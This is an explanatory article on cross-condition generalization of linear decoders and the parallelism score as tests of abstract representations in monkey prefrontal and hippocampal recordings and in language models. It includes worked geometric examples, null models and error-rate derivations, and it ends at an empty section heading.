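# Cross-Condition Generalization of Decoders as a Test of Abstract Representation

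## What does it mean for a variable to be encoded in an abstract format?

Neuroscientists say that a variable, such as the colour of an object or the current rule in a game, is in an abstract format when a brain area or an artificial neural network encodes it in a similar way across different situations. The test for this is called cross-condition generalization. A researcher trains a decoder, a classifier that reads the variable from neural activity, on some of the conditions in an experiment and then applies it to the others. If the decoder still works, the variable is encoded similarly in both sets of conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) gave the test its present form and its usual measure, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which is the decoder's accuracy on left-out conditions, averaged over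 the chosen ways of leaving conditions out. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where decoders are usually called "probes".

### Activity as points in a space

Suppose a researcher records 100 neurons while a monkey looks at a picture, and counts the spikes that each neuron fires in the following second. The 100 counts are the coordinates of one point in a space with 100 axes, one for each neuron. In an artificial network, the axes are the units of a layer. Neurons are noisy, so the point lands in a slightly different place each time the monkey sees the same picture, and many trials produce a cloud of points. The centroid is the centre of this cloud, which is the mean activity vector. The geometry of a representation is the arrangement of its centroids, one for each condition.

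A condition is one combination of the values of all the variables in the experiment. In Bernardi and colleagues' task, monkeys learned which of four pictures led to a reward and which called for releasing a button, and these rules changed without warning each time the "context" switched. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, but four conditions are enough to show the geometry. These use two pictures, A and C, where A brings a reward only in context 1 and C only in context 2. Three binary variables describe each of these four conditions: context, value (reward or no reward) and picture.

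A dichotomy is any division of the conditions into two groups. Each dichotomy, named or not, is a variable that a decoder might read. A dichotomy is balanced if its two groups are equal in size. Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies, which here are context, value and picture, and eight conditions have 35.

A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It therefore divides the space of neural activity with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) and gives a different answer on each side.

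Researchers usually check a decoder by cross-validation. They train it on some of the trials, test it on the rest, and rotate the roles until every trial has been used for testing. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, point out that success already shows some consistency, because whatever the decoder learned in training must also be present in the test trials. But the training and test trials come from the same conditions. For example, if the training set has fifty trials with picture A in context 1, the test set has a few more trials with that picture in that context.

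### Why ordinary decoding is a weak test

A linear decoder can read out context even when the centroids lie at random, so that nothing about the activity in one condition predicts the activity in another. A linear decoder of N neurons has N + 1 free parameters, which are its N weights and a threshold. Giving each of m centroids a prescribed output means solving m linear equations in those parameters. If the centroids lie at random and N is at least m − 1, the equations have a solution for any choice of outputs. With eight conditions, a few hundred neurons are far more than the minimum, so a linear boundary exists for all 35 dichotomies, including those that group conditions with nothing in common. Accuracy drops only if noise makes the clouds around the centroids wide enough to overlap across the boundary.

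High accuracy in ordinary decoding shows that the conditions evoke different patterns of activity, but not whether the two conditions of context 1 share anything that the conditions of context 2 lack. In the monkey recordings, for example, most of the 35 dichotomies were decodable, but very few generalized across conditions.

Bernardi and colleagues measure the abundance of readable dichotomies with shattering dimensionality (SD), which is a linear decoder's accuracy averaged over all balanced dichotomies. "Shattering" means separating a set of points in every possible way. A high SD is useful because a simple readout can then produce many different responses to the same set of conditions. But a random arrangement has no link between one instance of a context and another.

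### Four arrangements of the same conditions

Four geometries, which Bernardi and colleagues draw with three neurons and four conditions, show how decoding and generalization come apart. One equation covers all four. Let k be +1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2, and let r be +1 with a reward and −1 without. Whatever the arrangement, the centroid of each condition has the form

centroid(k, r) = m + k·a + r·b + k·r·d

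where m is the mean of the four centroids, a is the part that changes with context, b the part that changes with value, and d the part that changes with the combination. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the same expansion for networks that classify shapes and colours. In the example here, the product k·r is +1 for picture A and −1 for picture C, so d is also the part that changes with the picture.

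Single neurons differ in which of these vectors they contribute to. A neuron whose firing depends only on context has pure selectivity. A neuron whose firing is a weighted sum of context and value has linear mixed selectivity, and its entries in a and b are non-zero while its entry in d is zero. If its entry in d is also non-zero, its mixed selectivity is non-linear, because the effect of context on its firing depends on value. Most neurons in the monkey recordings had mixed selectivity, and neurons that responded to a single variable were rare.

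The coding direction of context is the vector from one context to the other with the other variables held fixed. It is 2(a + d) with a reward and 2(a − d) without one, where a is the component shared by both reward conditions and d is the component that changes sign between them. How closely the two directions agree depends on the size of d relative to a.

| Arrangement | Vectors | A linear decoder reads | Generalizes | SD |
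|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | a, b and d, about equally long | context, value, picture | nothing | 1 |
| Clusters | a only | context | context | 0.67 |
| Square | a and b | context, value | context, value | 0.83 |
| Distorted square | a and b, with a shorter d | context, value, picture | context, value | 1 |

The SD values are idealized: they leave out noise and count an unreadable dichotomy as 0.5.

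If the points are random in a high-dimensional space, a, b and d are about equally long and nearly orthogonal, so a + d and a − d are also nearly orthogonal. A boundary that separates the contexts on rewarded trials is then as likely to put each unrewarded centroid on the wrong side as on the right one. CCGP is therefore at chance, even though decoding accuracy for the same variable would be perfect under ordinary cross-validation.

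The simplest way to make a context decoder generalize is to cluster the activity by context. If the two conditions of context 1 share one location in activity space and those of context 2 share another, any boundary that separates the contexts on rewarded trials also separates them on unrewarded trials. But the activity then encodes only context, so value and picture can't be decoded and shattering dimensionality (SD) falls towards chance.

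The square preserves two variables, with context along one side and value along the other. Because d is zero, the coding direction of context is the same whatever the reward. This geometry is factorized, meaning that each variable has its own coding direction, which does not depend on the values of the other variables. The sides of the square need not line up with single neurons. Rotating the square in neural activity space turns pure selectivity into linear mixed selectivity without changing a linear decoder's performance, so in principle a population can hold as many abstract variables as it has neurons.

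No straight line can separate picture A from picture C in the square, because A's two centroids sit at opposite corners and C's sit at the other two. This pattern is called exclusive-or (XOR), after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A decoder trained to identify the picture in context 1 alone would do very well there, because A is the rewarded picture and the decoder can rely on the direction of value. The same decoder would get every trial wrong in context 2, where C is the rewarded picture. A failure to generalize can therefore produce accuracy far below chance as well as accuracy near chance.

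Moderately distorting the square by adding a small d lifts the four points out of their common plane. A decoder can then separate the diagonals, provided the noise along d is small, and the coding directions of context stay close to parallel. If d is a third as long as a and at right angles to it, the angle between a + d and a − d is about 37 degrees, with a cosine of 0.8. Although there is usually a tradeoff between SD and CCGP, Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of distortions gave high SD and high CCGP for several variables together.

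### The operational definition

Bernardi and colleagues define a variable as being in an abstract format when CCGP differs significantly from what the decoder would achieve if the centroids were at random locations. This comparison matters because a decoder can generalize well by chance, especially when there are few conditions.

In ordinary speech, justice and number are abstract because no one can see or touch them. The operational sense of "abstract" doesn't depend on a variable's subject matter. In the monkey task, context was hidden and the action of the monkey's hand was concrete, yet the researchers applied the same test to both. Whether a variable counts as abstract also depends on which population of neurons is tested, and when. Action passed the test in prefrontal cortex but failed it in the hippocampus, even though an ordinary decoder could still read it there.

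Another everyday sense of abstracting, finding what several examples share, is closer to the operational definition. A conference summary of the same work, in the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), starts from that idea. Neurons could do this by discarding all information about the individual examples, but they could then represent only one variable, as the clusters do. The operational definition allows neurons to keep this information as long as it leaves the variable's coding direction roughly unchanged.

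The definition also concerns conditions that are new to the decoder but may be familiar to the animal. The monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a geometry that lets a decoder generalize would also help the animal in situations it has never encountered. They grant that this may not always hold, but think it reasonable when the new situations resemble familiar ones.

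### Disentangled and untangled representations

Machine-learning researchers call a representation like the square "disentangled" because it separates the independent factors behind the data, such as the shape, colour and position of an object in an image. Several methods try to learn such representations without labels. A perfectly disentangled representation has as many dimensions as variables and encodes each variable in an abstract format.

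A representation can encode variables in an abstract format without being factorized. The distorted square, for example, encodes context and value in an abstract format, but it is not factorized because its centroids do not lie in a plane. Testing for generalization is therefore more lenient than requiring disentanglement. This leniency suits real data, where exact squares are unlikely.

"Untangled" does not mean the same thing as "abstract." Vision scientists use it to describe how representations of objects change between the eye and the higher visual areas. In the activity of the retina, all the views of a car form a curved sheet of points, folded up with the sheets of other objects. Later processing pulls the sheets apart until a flat boundary can separate cars from everything else. A claim of untangling concerns only that one classification and usually does not cover how other variables,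 such as the car's size or position, are arranged.

### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists were testing decoders across conditions well before 2020. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) described a version in which the conditions are moments in time. Researchers train a decoder on brain activity at one moment and test it at all the others. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or differed. Decoders could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound began, but each decoder worked only near the moment it was trained on. The information lasted while the activity pattern carrying it kept changing. Training and testing a separate decoder at each moment would not have revealed that change.

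Kaplan and colleagues grouped such studies under the name "cross-classification" and proposed it as a test of abstraction. One of their examples is a 2008 brain-imaging study by Dinstein and colleagues, in which people performed or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal cortex, one classifier could identify the gestures people performed and another could identify those they watched, but a classifier trained on one kind failed on the other. The region might contain two intermingled populations of neurons, one for performing gestures and one for watching them. Or the method may not have been sensitive enough, since a later group that selected its measurement points differently did find transfer in the same area.

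In *Abstract context representations in primate amygdala and prefrontal cortex*, Saez, Rigotti and colleagues (2015) applied the approach to a context that no single stimulus reveals. Each context was a set of associations between stimuli and rewards, and the activity of neurons in both brain areas reflected which set was in effect. Most of this earlier work dealt with one variable at a time, whereas the 2020 study tested every balanced dichotomy of the conditions and compared each with a random geometry.

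In separate work on word vectors, Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that in a network trained on text, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In the vocabulary used here, gender is the variable, royal and common are the conditions, and the two coding directions are nearly parallel. Bernardi and colleagues noted the similarity to their own geometry. The regularity is less general than the example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but fewer than 30% in a larger, more varied one.

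The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to neural networks in general, and work on language models now relies heavily on it. In the version Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A strong form of the hypothesis covers all features and is false as stated, because language models arrange some features differently, such as the days of the week, which they place in a circle. A weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to refute because a failure for one feature, model or layer is little evidence about others. How well a linear probe decodes a variable also depends heavily on how the variable is defined. Linear probes of a network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the variable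 was whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that training to predict the next word produces linear structure. Lee and colleagues observe that the proof applies only to a model's last layer, while most probes read from earlier layers.

"Linear" also covers two different claims, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026) insist on separating in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The first is that changing a concept always shifts the activity by about the same vector, as with "king" and "queen". The second is that some linear decoder can recover the concept. Random centroids satisfy only the second, so a successful probe in familiar conditions cannot establish a constant shift. The alignment of coding directions across conditions is direct evidence of whether the shift is constant,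 since Yang and colleagues show that perfectly parallel coding directions are equivalent to the formal definition of a linearly represented binary concept.

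## How are cross-condition generalization and parallelism measured?

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a decoding accuracy, so measuring it requires training and testing decoders. The parallelism score (PS) can be computed from the condition centroids alone, because it is the average cosine between a variable's coding directions in different conditions. Bernardi and colleagues defined both for the eight conditions of their monkey task, which are the combinations of context, value and action (whether the monkey had to release the button or keep holding it). Later studies use the same method with small changes, some of which can move a variable's score from perfect to chance.

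### Computing CCGP

There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight. A choice and its complement divide the conditions identically, which leaves 35 balanced dichotomies. The procedure for each dichotomy is:

1. Call one group of four conditions positive and the other negative.
2. Set aside one positive and one negative condition.
3. Train a linear decoder to separate the three remaining positive conditions from the three remaining negative ones. The usual choice is a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side.
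4. Test the decoder on trials from the two conditions set aside, and record the fraction it classifies correctly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 16 splits (four possible positive conditions times four possible negative ones) and average the results.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) applies the same 16 splits to recordings from two other monkeys. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies them to the activity of language models.

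When a context decoder is trained on three of the four combinations of value and action in each context, the training data always include rewarded and unrewarded trials and both actions. Only the combination of context, value and action is new at testing. The decoder can also be trained on one or two conditions per context, but Bernardi and colleagues note that larger training sets typically lead to better generalization.

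### Computing the parallelism score

To compute the PS of context, researchers pair each of the four conditions of context 1 with a different condition of context 2. Each pair gives a coding vector from one centroid to the other. Researchers scale the four vectors to length one, so that only their directions count, and average the cosines of the six angles between them. They repeat this for every other way of pairing the conditions and keep the highest average.

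As a formula, let f(c) be the centroid of condition c, let p₁ to p₄ be the positive conditions and n₁ to n₄ the negative ones, and let π be a pairing that matches pᵢ with n_π(i). Then

vᵢ = [f(pᵢ) − f(n_π(i))] / |f(pᵢ) − f(n_π(i))|

PS = max over π of (1/6) Σ_{i<j} vᵢ · vⱼ

There are 4! = 24 pairings. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, a decoder trained on a single pair of conditions would have its weights along the coding vector, so the angles between coding vectors are relevant to whether such a decoder transfers.

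Bernardi and colleagues search all 24 pairings to avoid assuming which one is right. A condition in context 1 could be matched to one in context 2 by picture, value or action, and most of the 35 dichotomies have no natural matching. The search is fast with eight conditions, but sixteen conditions have 8! = 40,320 pairings, each with 28 cosines to average.

An experimenter who knows the underlying variables can instead use a fixed pairing of conditions. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) pair conditions that differ only in one variable, and average the cosines between the resulting coding vectors without taking a maximum. With four conditions, this gives two coding vectors and one cosine, the measure that Yang and colleagues use.

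The PS is 1 when all coding vectors are parallel and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. How negative it can be depends on the number of coding vectors. Two vectors can point in opposite directions, giving a cosine of −1, but four cannot all oppose one another, so their average cosine is never below −1/3.

### A worked example

Take three neurons and four conditions, with the centroids at these firing rates:

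| | Unrewarded | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (0, 0, h) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Context 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, h) |

The first neuron encodes context and the second encodes value. The third fires at rate h for picture C (unrewarded in context 1, rewarded in context 2) and at rate 0 for picture A. When h is 0, the centroids form a square, and raising h lifts two opposite corners out of the plane.

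The coding vector of context is (2, 0, −h) on unrewarded trials and (2, 0, h) on rewarded trials. Their dot product is 4 − h² and both have length √(4 + h²), so the cosine is

(4 − h²) / (4 + h²)

The other possible pairing gives the vectors (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0), whose cosine is 0. The PS of context is therefore (4 − h²)/(4 + h²) when h is at most 2. Yang and colleagues write this as (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν, here h²/4, is the squared strength of the combination component relative to that of the variable itself.

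At h = 0, the PS is 1. Decoders for context and value transfer perfectly between matched conditions, but no linear decoder can separate the pictures because they form the XOR pattern.

At h = 1 the PS is 0.6. A support vector machine trained to decode context from the two unrewarded centroids puts its boundary halfway between them. It computes 2x − z − 1.5, where x and z are the rates of the first and third neurons, and classifies the input as context 2 if the result is positive. The training centroids score −2.5 and 2.5, and the held-out rewarded centroids score −1.5 and 1.5. The rewarded centroids are therefore on the correct sides of the boundary, at 0.6 times the training centroids' distance from it. This ratio equals the PS because the arrangement is symmetrical.

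The pictures are now decodable because a boundary at z = 0.5 separates them, but their CCGP is 0. A decoder trained to identify the picture in context 1 computes 2y − z − 1.5, where y is the rate of the second neuron, and classifies the picture as A if the result is positive. It still relies mainly on value, as in the undistorted square, so it misclassifies both pictures in context 2, where A scores −1.5 and C scores 1.5. The other three ways of training on one A condition and one C condition fail in the same way.

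At h = 2, all four centroids are equally far from one another. The PS of context is 0, and the rewarded centroids lie on the boundary of a decoder trained on the unrewarded ones. Noise then puts half of their trials on each side, so accuracy is at chance. Random centroids also approach equal distances when there are many neurons.

| h | PS of context | CCGP of context, matched splits | CCGP of context, all four splits | Picture decodable? | CCGP of picture |
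|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |

These accuracies assume that the noise is small compared with the distances to the boundary.

### How the choice of splits changes CCGP

The table has two columns for the CCGP of context because the four ways to train on one condition per context fall into two kinds. In the two matched splits, the training conditions are both unrewarded or both rewarded. In the two diagonal splits, one is unrewarded and the other rewarded, such as context 1 unrewarded against context 2 rewarded. The training conditions in a diagonal split differ in value as much as in context, so the training data do not determine which of the two the decoder should report.

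In the example, a decoder trained on (0, 0, h) and (2, 2, h) has its boundary where x + y = 2. Both held-out centroids, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), lie on this boundary for any h, so the accuracy is 0.5. The other diagonal split also gives 0.5. At h = 0 or h = 1, the average over all four splits is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75, even though context transfers perfectly between rewarded and unrewarded trials.

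The effect is larger if one variable is encoded more strongly than the other. Stretching the square into a rectangle with a longer context side makes the decoder separate conditions by context on diagonal splits, so the CCGP of context rises to 1. The decoder for value gets both diagonal splits wrong, so the CCGP of value falls to chance level, 0.5, although the two coding directions for value are still perfectly parallel.

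Averaging over all splits also makes the scores of different dichotomies depend on each other. Swapping the labels of a split's two held-out conditions gives a split of another balanced dichotomy. The training set and decoder stay the same, but every correct test answer becomes wrong and vice versa, so the accuracies of the two splits add up to 1. Since all splits can be paired this way, the average CCGP over all balanced dichotomies is exactly 0.5, whatever the geometry. In the example at h = 0 or h = 1, context and value score 0.75 each and picture scores 0. Under this rule, two equally strong variables in a four-condition design can't score higher than 0.75.

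Using eight conditions, with three training conditions per side, largely avoids the problem. Suppose the eight centroids form a box, with context along one edge. The training conditions are then three corners of one face and three corners of the opposite face. Viewed along the context edge, the two triangles always overlap, so the shortest line between them is parallel to that edge, and the support vector machine places its boundary perpendicular to it. Without noise, context, value and action therefore all have a CCGP of 1, whatever the edge lengths. This result depends on the decoder. Strong regularization, a penalty on large weights, moves a decoder's direction towards the difference between the two class means. If the context edge has length a and the other two have lengths b and c, a decoder that uses exactly that difference misclassifies some held-out conditions of context when b² +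 c² exceeds 3a².

Published studies differ in which splits they use:

- Alleman and colleagues train on one setting of the other variables and test on all the remaining settings. With three variables, a context decoder might learn from rewarded, button-released trials only, and the result is an average over four such training sets. All of these splits are matched, but the decoder has no chance to learn to ignore value and action.
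- *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026) applies matched splits to two-by-two designs in human brain data. In one of them, the decoder learns to tell animate from inanimate images among small objects and is tested among large ones, then the other way round, and the two accuracies are averaged.
- *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, a study of networks that perform many tasks, trains a decoder on one pair of tasks, such as a "Go" task and its "Anti" version, and tests it only on pairs with an analogous relationship.
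- The software package decodanda averages over cross-condition splits that follow a rule named "OneOut", unless the user picks another.

A matched split is the natural choice for testing whether the code for context holds when value changes, but the researcher must know what the other variables are. Surveying all 35 dichotomies without that knowledge requires averaging over all splits. A CCGP of 0.75 can therefore be the highest possible score for two equally strong variables under one splitting rule and a sign of partial failure under another, so scores from different designs are hard to compare without knowing which splits were used.

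### Two null models

To find out how high a score can get by luck, Bernardi and colleagues use two kinds of artificial data.

In the shuffle, researchers randomly reassign the condition labels of each neuron's trials separately, keeping the number of trials per condition. This destroys almost everything except the distribution of each neuron's firing rates. They then repeat the analysis on shuffled data many times. If the real score lies outside the range of shuffled scores, they can reject the hypothesis that the activity contains no information about the conditions, which is the relevant hypothesis for ordinary decoding accuracy.

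For CCGP, a shuffle null is too easy to reject. Shuffling makes all the centroids nearly coincide, so the test trials scatter over both sides of the boundary and accuracy stays close to 0.5. When the centroids are random but well separated, the trials from each held-out condition fall almost entirely on one side, so single splits give accuracies near 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a decoder learns context from one pair of conditions and is tested on the other, and the four centroids lie at random in a high-dimensional space. If the noise is small, the decoder classifies both held-out conditions correctly about one time in five. Many of these chance successes would look significant against a shuffle null.

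The geometric random model addresses this. It keeps the conditions distinct and randomizes where they are:

1. Draw a new centroid for each condition from a Gaussian distribution that has the same width in every direction.
2. Rescale the new centroids so that their total variance equals that of the real ones.
3. Move each condition's cloud of trials to its new centroid, and permute the neurons within the cloud, using a different permutation for each condition.
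4. Compute CCGP as for the real data, and repeat with many random arrangements.

The permutation in step 3 rotates each cloud while preserving its shape. Bernardi and colleagues could have used round clouds, but training on those would be essentially the same as training on the centroids alone. If the CCGP of the real data falls outside the range of this model, that rules out a random arrangement with the same overall spread and similarly shaped noise, and the definition of an abstract format rests on this comparison.

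For each measure, Bernardi and colleagues plot a range of two standard deviations on either side of chance, using whichever model gives the wider range. That is the geometric model for CCGP and the shuffle for decoding accuracy and the PS. A shuffle is less of a problem for the PS because the score ignores distances, and the small differences between shuffled centroids point in random directions. They also simulate a perfectly factorized box of centroids, but they use it to test whether the recorded geometry is more complicated than a box.

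Fascianelli et al. and Zeng and Wang simplify the geometric model by permuting the neurons (or the dimensions of a language model's activity) separately for each condition, rather than drawing new centroids. Each permutation moves a condition's centroid together with its cloud. But if context 1 raised the activity of every neuron by the same amount, no permutation would remove that difference. The null data would then generalize across conditions too, so the comparison would miss a genuine shared direction.

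### Why the other dichotomies are not a null distribution

Bernardi and colleagues reject using the unnamed dichotomies as a baseline to test whether context stands out among the 35 scores from the same data. They argue that the dichotomies are different questions about the same geometry and that their scores are correlated.

The correlations are strong. With suitable labeling of the groups, any balanced dichotomy of eight conditions agrees with 16 of the others on six of the eight conditions, and it is independent of the remaining 18. Fascianelli and colleagues point out that the number of dichotomies grows almost exponentially with the number of conditions, while the number of values needed to describe the full geometry grows only as about the square. For eight conditions, 28 distances between centroids determine the arrangement from which all 35 scores come.

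An extreme case shows what this does to a baseline. Suppose activity forms two tight clusters, one for each context, and encodes nothing else. A decoder can then do no better than give each cluster the answer that most of its training trials call for. Going through the 16 splits of each dichotomy gives these scores:

| Dichotomies | Number | CCGP |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 | 1 |
| Agree with context on six conditions | 16 | 0.75 |
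| Independent of context | 18 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.5, as it must be. The 16 dichotomies at 0.75 score above chance because of context. The 18 at 0.25 are below chance because leaving out one condition per side unbalances the training set. If the held-out positive condition belongs to context 1 and the held-out negative one to context 2, the remaining positive conditions come mostly from context 2 and the remaining negative ones mostly from context 1, so the decoder learns the wrong association. The standard deviation of the 35 scores is 0.26. Context, with a perfect score, is less than two standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who used the other dichotomies as the null distribution would conclude that nothing was abstract.

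Ranking the 35 scores is still useful for checking whether context generalizes better than other groupings of the same conditions, including groupings that no one thought to name. But testing all of them creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If the null scores are roughly normal, about one dichotomy in 35 will exceed the upper two-standard-deviation limit by chance. Bernardi and colleagues chose context, value and action in advance. Zeng and Wang, who compare two groups of sessions, correct their significance tests for 35 comparisons and also require the score to exceed the 95th percentile of the null model.

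### The bias from taking the best pairing

The PS is biased upwards because it is defined as a maximum over pairings. If centroids are random, the average cosine for any pairing chosen in advance has an expected value of 0, but the highest average among several pairings tends to be positive. With four random centroids and only two pairings, the expected PS is about 0.04 in 100 dimensions and more than 0.1 in 10. The bias matters most for small populations, or for activity that occupies few dimensions. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for a PS. Bernardi and colleagues instead estimate the chance level by running the same search over pairings on their shuffled data, so it includes the same bias.

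The maximum can also hide a reversal. In the worked example at h = 3, the coding directions of context on rewarded and unrewarded trials have a cosine of −0.38, and a decoder trained on one pair gets both conditions of the other pair wrong. The alternative pairing has a cosine of 0, so the PS is 0, which suggests an absence of structure rather than a reversal. A fixed pairing would have given −0.38. For the same data, the PS is always at least as high as the score from a fixed pairing, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

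A high PS does not guarantee a high CCGP, even when the chance level is right, because the PS does not account for the noise or the distances between centroids.

### Preparing the data

Neurons differ widely in how much they fire, and without normalization the most active ones would dominate every distance and angle. Bernardi and colleagues therefore z-score each recorded neuron's activity, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation across trials. When Zeng and Wang z-score neurons for CCGP, they compute the means and standard deviations from the training conditions only, so that the held-out conditions don't affect the scaling.

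Dividing each neuron's activity by its standard deviation changes the angles between coding vectors, while subtracting the same mean from all the data does not. In the worked example at h = 1, the third neuron varies less than the other two, so z-scoring magnifies its activity relative to theirs. If every neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the PS of context falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Without noise, all three neurons would end up with equal variance, and the PS would fall to 0. The change is so large because the distortion is all in one neuron, but in large populations too, the PS describes the normalized activity and can change with the normalization.

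Zeng and Wang also offer an optional step that reduces the activity to enough principal components, the directions in which it varies most, to account for 95% of the variance. Z-scoring afterwards gives weak components the same variance as strong ones. Their description of the PS includes no z-scoring, so their two measures can be computed on differently scaled versions of the same activity.

A decoder needs the activity of all its neurons at once, which is a problem when they were recorded in different sessions. Bernardi and colleagues assemble artificial trials by drawing, for each neuron, a random trial from the same condition. They keep neurons with at least ten suitable trials per condition and draw 10,000 artificial trials for each training condition. This discards any tendency of neurons to fluctuate together, which can change the shape of the noise and so the position of the decoder's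 boundary. The loss is hard to avoid because few of their neurons were recorded simultaneously. Language models don't have this problem because all their units can be read in the same pass.

The decoder can learn from these single trials or from the centroids alone. A support vector machine trained on centroids depends only on the geometry of the means, while one trained on single trials also depends on the noise and relies less on directions in which trials from the same condition vary widely. The main CCGP results for the monkeys come from single trials, which makes them closer to what another brain area could read out from noisy activity. The centroid version of CCGP is closer to the PS.

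The number of trials also affects the PS. Errors in the estimated centroids lengthen the coding vectors in random directions, and these errors are independent across coding vectors because no condition belongs to two pairs. They therefore push the cosine for any given pairing towards 0. If the errors contribute as much to the squared length of the vectors as the true difference does, truly parallel directions have a cosine of about 0.5 on average. Having fewer trials can therefore be enough to make one group seem less abstract than another. Zeng and Wang draw the same number of trials from every condition, 15 by default. When Bernardi and colleagues compare correct trials with error trials, which are much rarer, they equalize the number of test trials and use samples of 180 neurons from each brain area.

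## When do parallel coding directions make a decoder transfer?

Nearly parallel coding directions, which give a high parallelism score (PS), help a decoder transfer but don't guarantee it, because errors also depend on the noise and on where the classes lie. Yang and colleagues derive the error rate of a transferred decoder from the cosine between two coding vectors. Their formula assumes the researcher has already adjusted the decoder's threshold to the new condition. Without that adjustment, a decoder can fail even when the coding vectors are exactly parallel.

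### From the cosine to the error rate

Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to tell squares from circles among red objects and tests it on blue ones. Let u_red be the coding vector of shape for red objects, from the mean activity for circles to the mean for squares. Let u_blue be the same vector for blue objects, and let α be the cosine of the angle between the two. The derivation has four steps:

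1. The decoder's weights are the unit vector along u_red, so its score for a sample is the sample's projection onto that direction.
2. The researcher centres the blue samples by subtracting the midpoint of the two blue means. Blue squares then have a mean of u_blue/2, and blue circles a mean of −u_blue/2.
3. Projecting a vector onto a direction multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between them. The mean scores are therefore α‖u_blue‖/2 for squares and −α‖u_blue‖/2 for circles.
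4. Noise spreads the scores around these means. The decoder reports a square whenever the score is positive, so it misclassifies a square when noise pushes the score below zero. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this happens with probability Φ(−α‖u_blue‖/2σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. By symmetry, circles have the same error rate.

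Writing u for the coding vector in the test condition,

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. The error is then about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5, 50% for α = 0 and 84% for α = −0.5.

The decoder uses only the direction of u_red, so the length of u_red does not appear in the formula. The separation and noise in the test condition matter as much as the angle. With ‖u‖/2σ = 10, a cosine of 0.3 gives an error of about 0.1%, whereas with ‖u‖/2σ = 0.25, perfectly parallel vectors give an error of 40%. One brain area can therefore have a higher PS than another but worse transfer.

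A larger α always lowers the error if ‖u‖ and σ stay fixed. But σ is the noise along the decoder's direction, so rotating the decoder can change σ as well as α. The formula also applies to a decoder that points along the difference between two means, which a support vector machine trained on noisy trials may not do. Yang and colleagues checked the formula on a small network they trained on artificial data, and it closely matched the measured error of a red-to-blue shape decoder as training went on.

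### What centring hides

Centring uses information from the test condition that the decoder did not have in training. If the two classes are equally common, the midpoint is the average of all test samples, so finding it requires no labels but still requires samples from the new condition.

An example with two neurons and two classes shows how much this can matter. In context 1 the class means are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and in context 2 they are at (3, 1) and (5, 1). Both coding vectors are (2, 0), so the PS is 1. A decoder trained in context 1 puts its boundary where the first neuron's rate is 1. Both classes of context 2 lie above that boundary, so the decoder assigns every trial to the second class and is 50% accurate. A decoder trained in context 2 puts its boundary at 4, assigns every trial of context 1 to the first class, and is also 50% accurate. After centring each context, the class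 means are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in both, and a decoder trained in either context transfers perfectly.

The error formula needs one more quantity to cover such cases. Let D be the distance between the midpoints of the two contexts, measured along the decoder's direction. If the threshold stays where training put it, then

error ≈ ½ Φ(−(α‖u‖/2 + D)/σ) + ½ Φ(−(α‖u‖/2 − D)/σ)

The two terms are the error rates of the two classes. When D is 0, they are equal and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When D is half the projected distance between the classes, one class mean lies on the boundary, so with little noise the error is about 25%. As D grows further, the error approaches 50% because the decoder assigns nearly every trial to the same class. In the three-neuron example of the PS, D was 0 because the rewarded and unrewarded midpoints differed only in the second neuron's rate, which the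 context decoder gave no weight.

Bernardi and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the angle between the coding directions of different variables. The four means in the two-neuron example are the corners of a parallelogram. Going from context 1 to context 2 shifts the activity by (3, 1), which is nearly parallel to the direction that separates the classes (cosine 0.95). Class and context both have a PS of 1, but neither variable's decoder transfers. If the means formed a rectangle, the shift between contexts would be perpendicular to the class direction, and the threshold learned in context 1 would still work in context 2.

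### Accuracy, centred accuracy and AUROC

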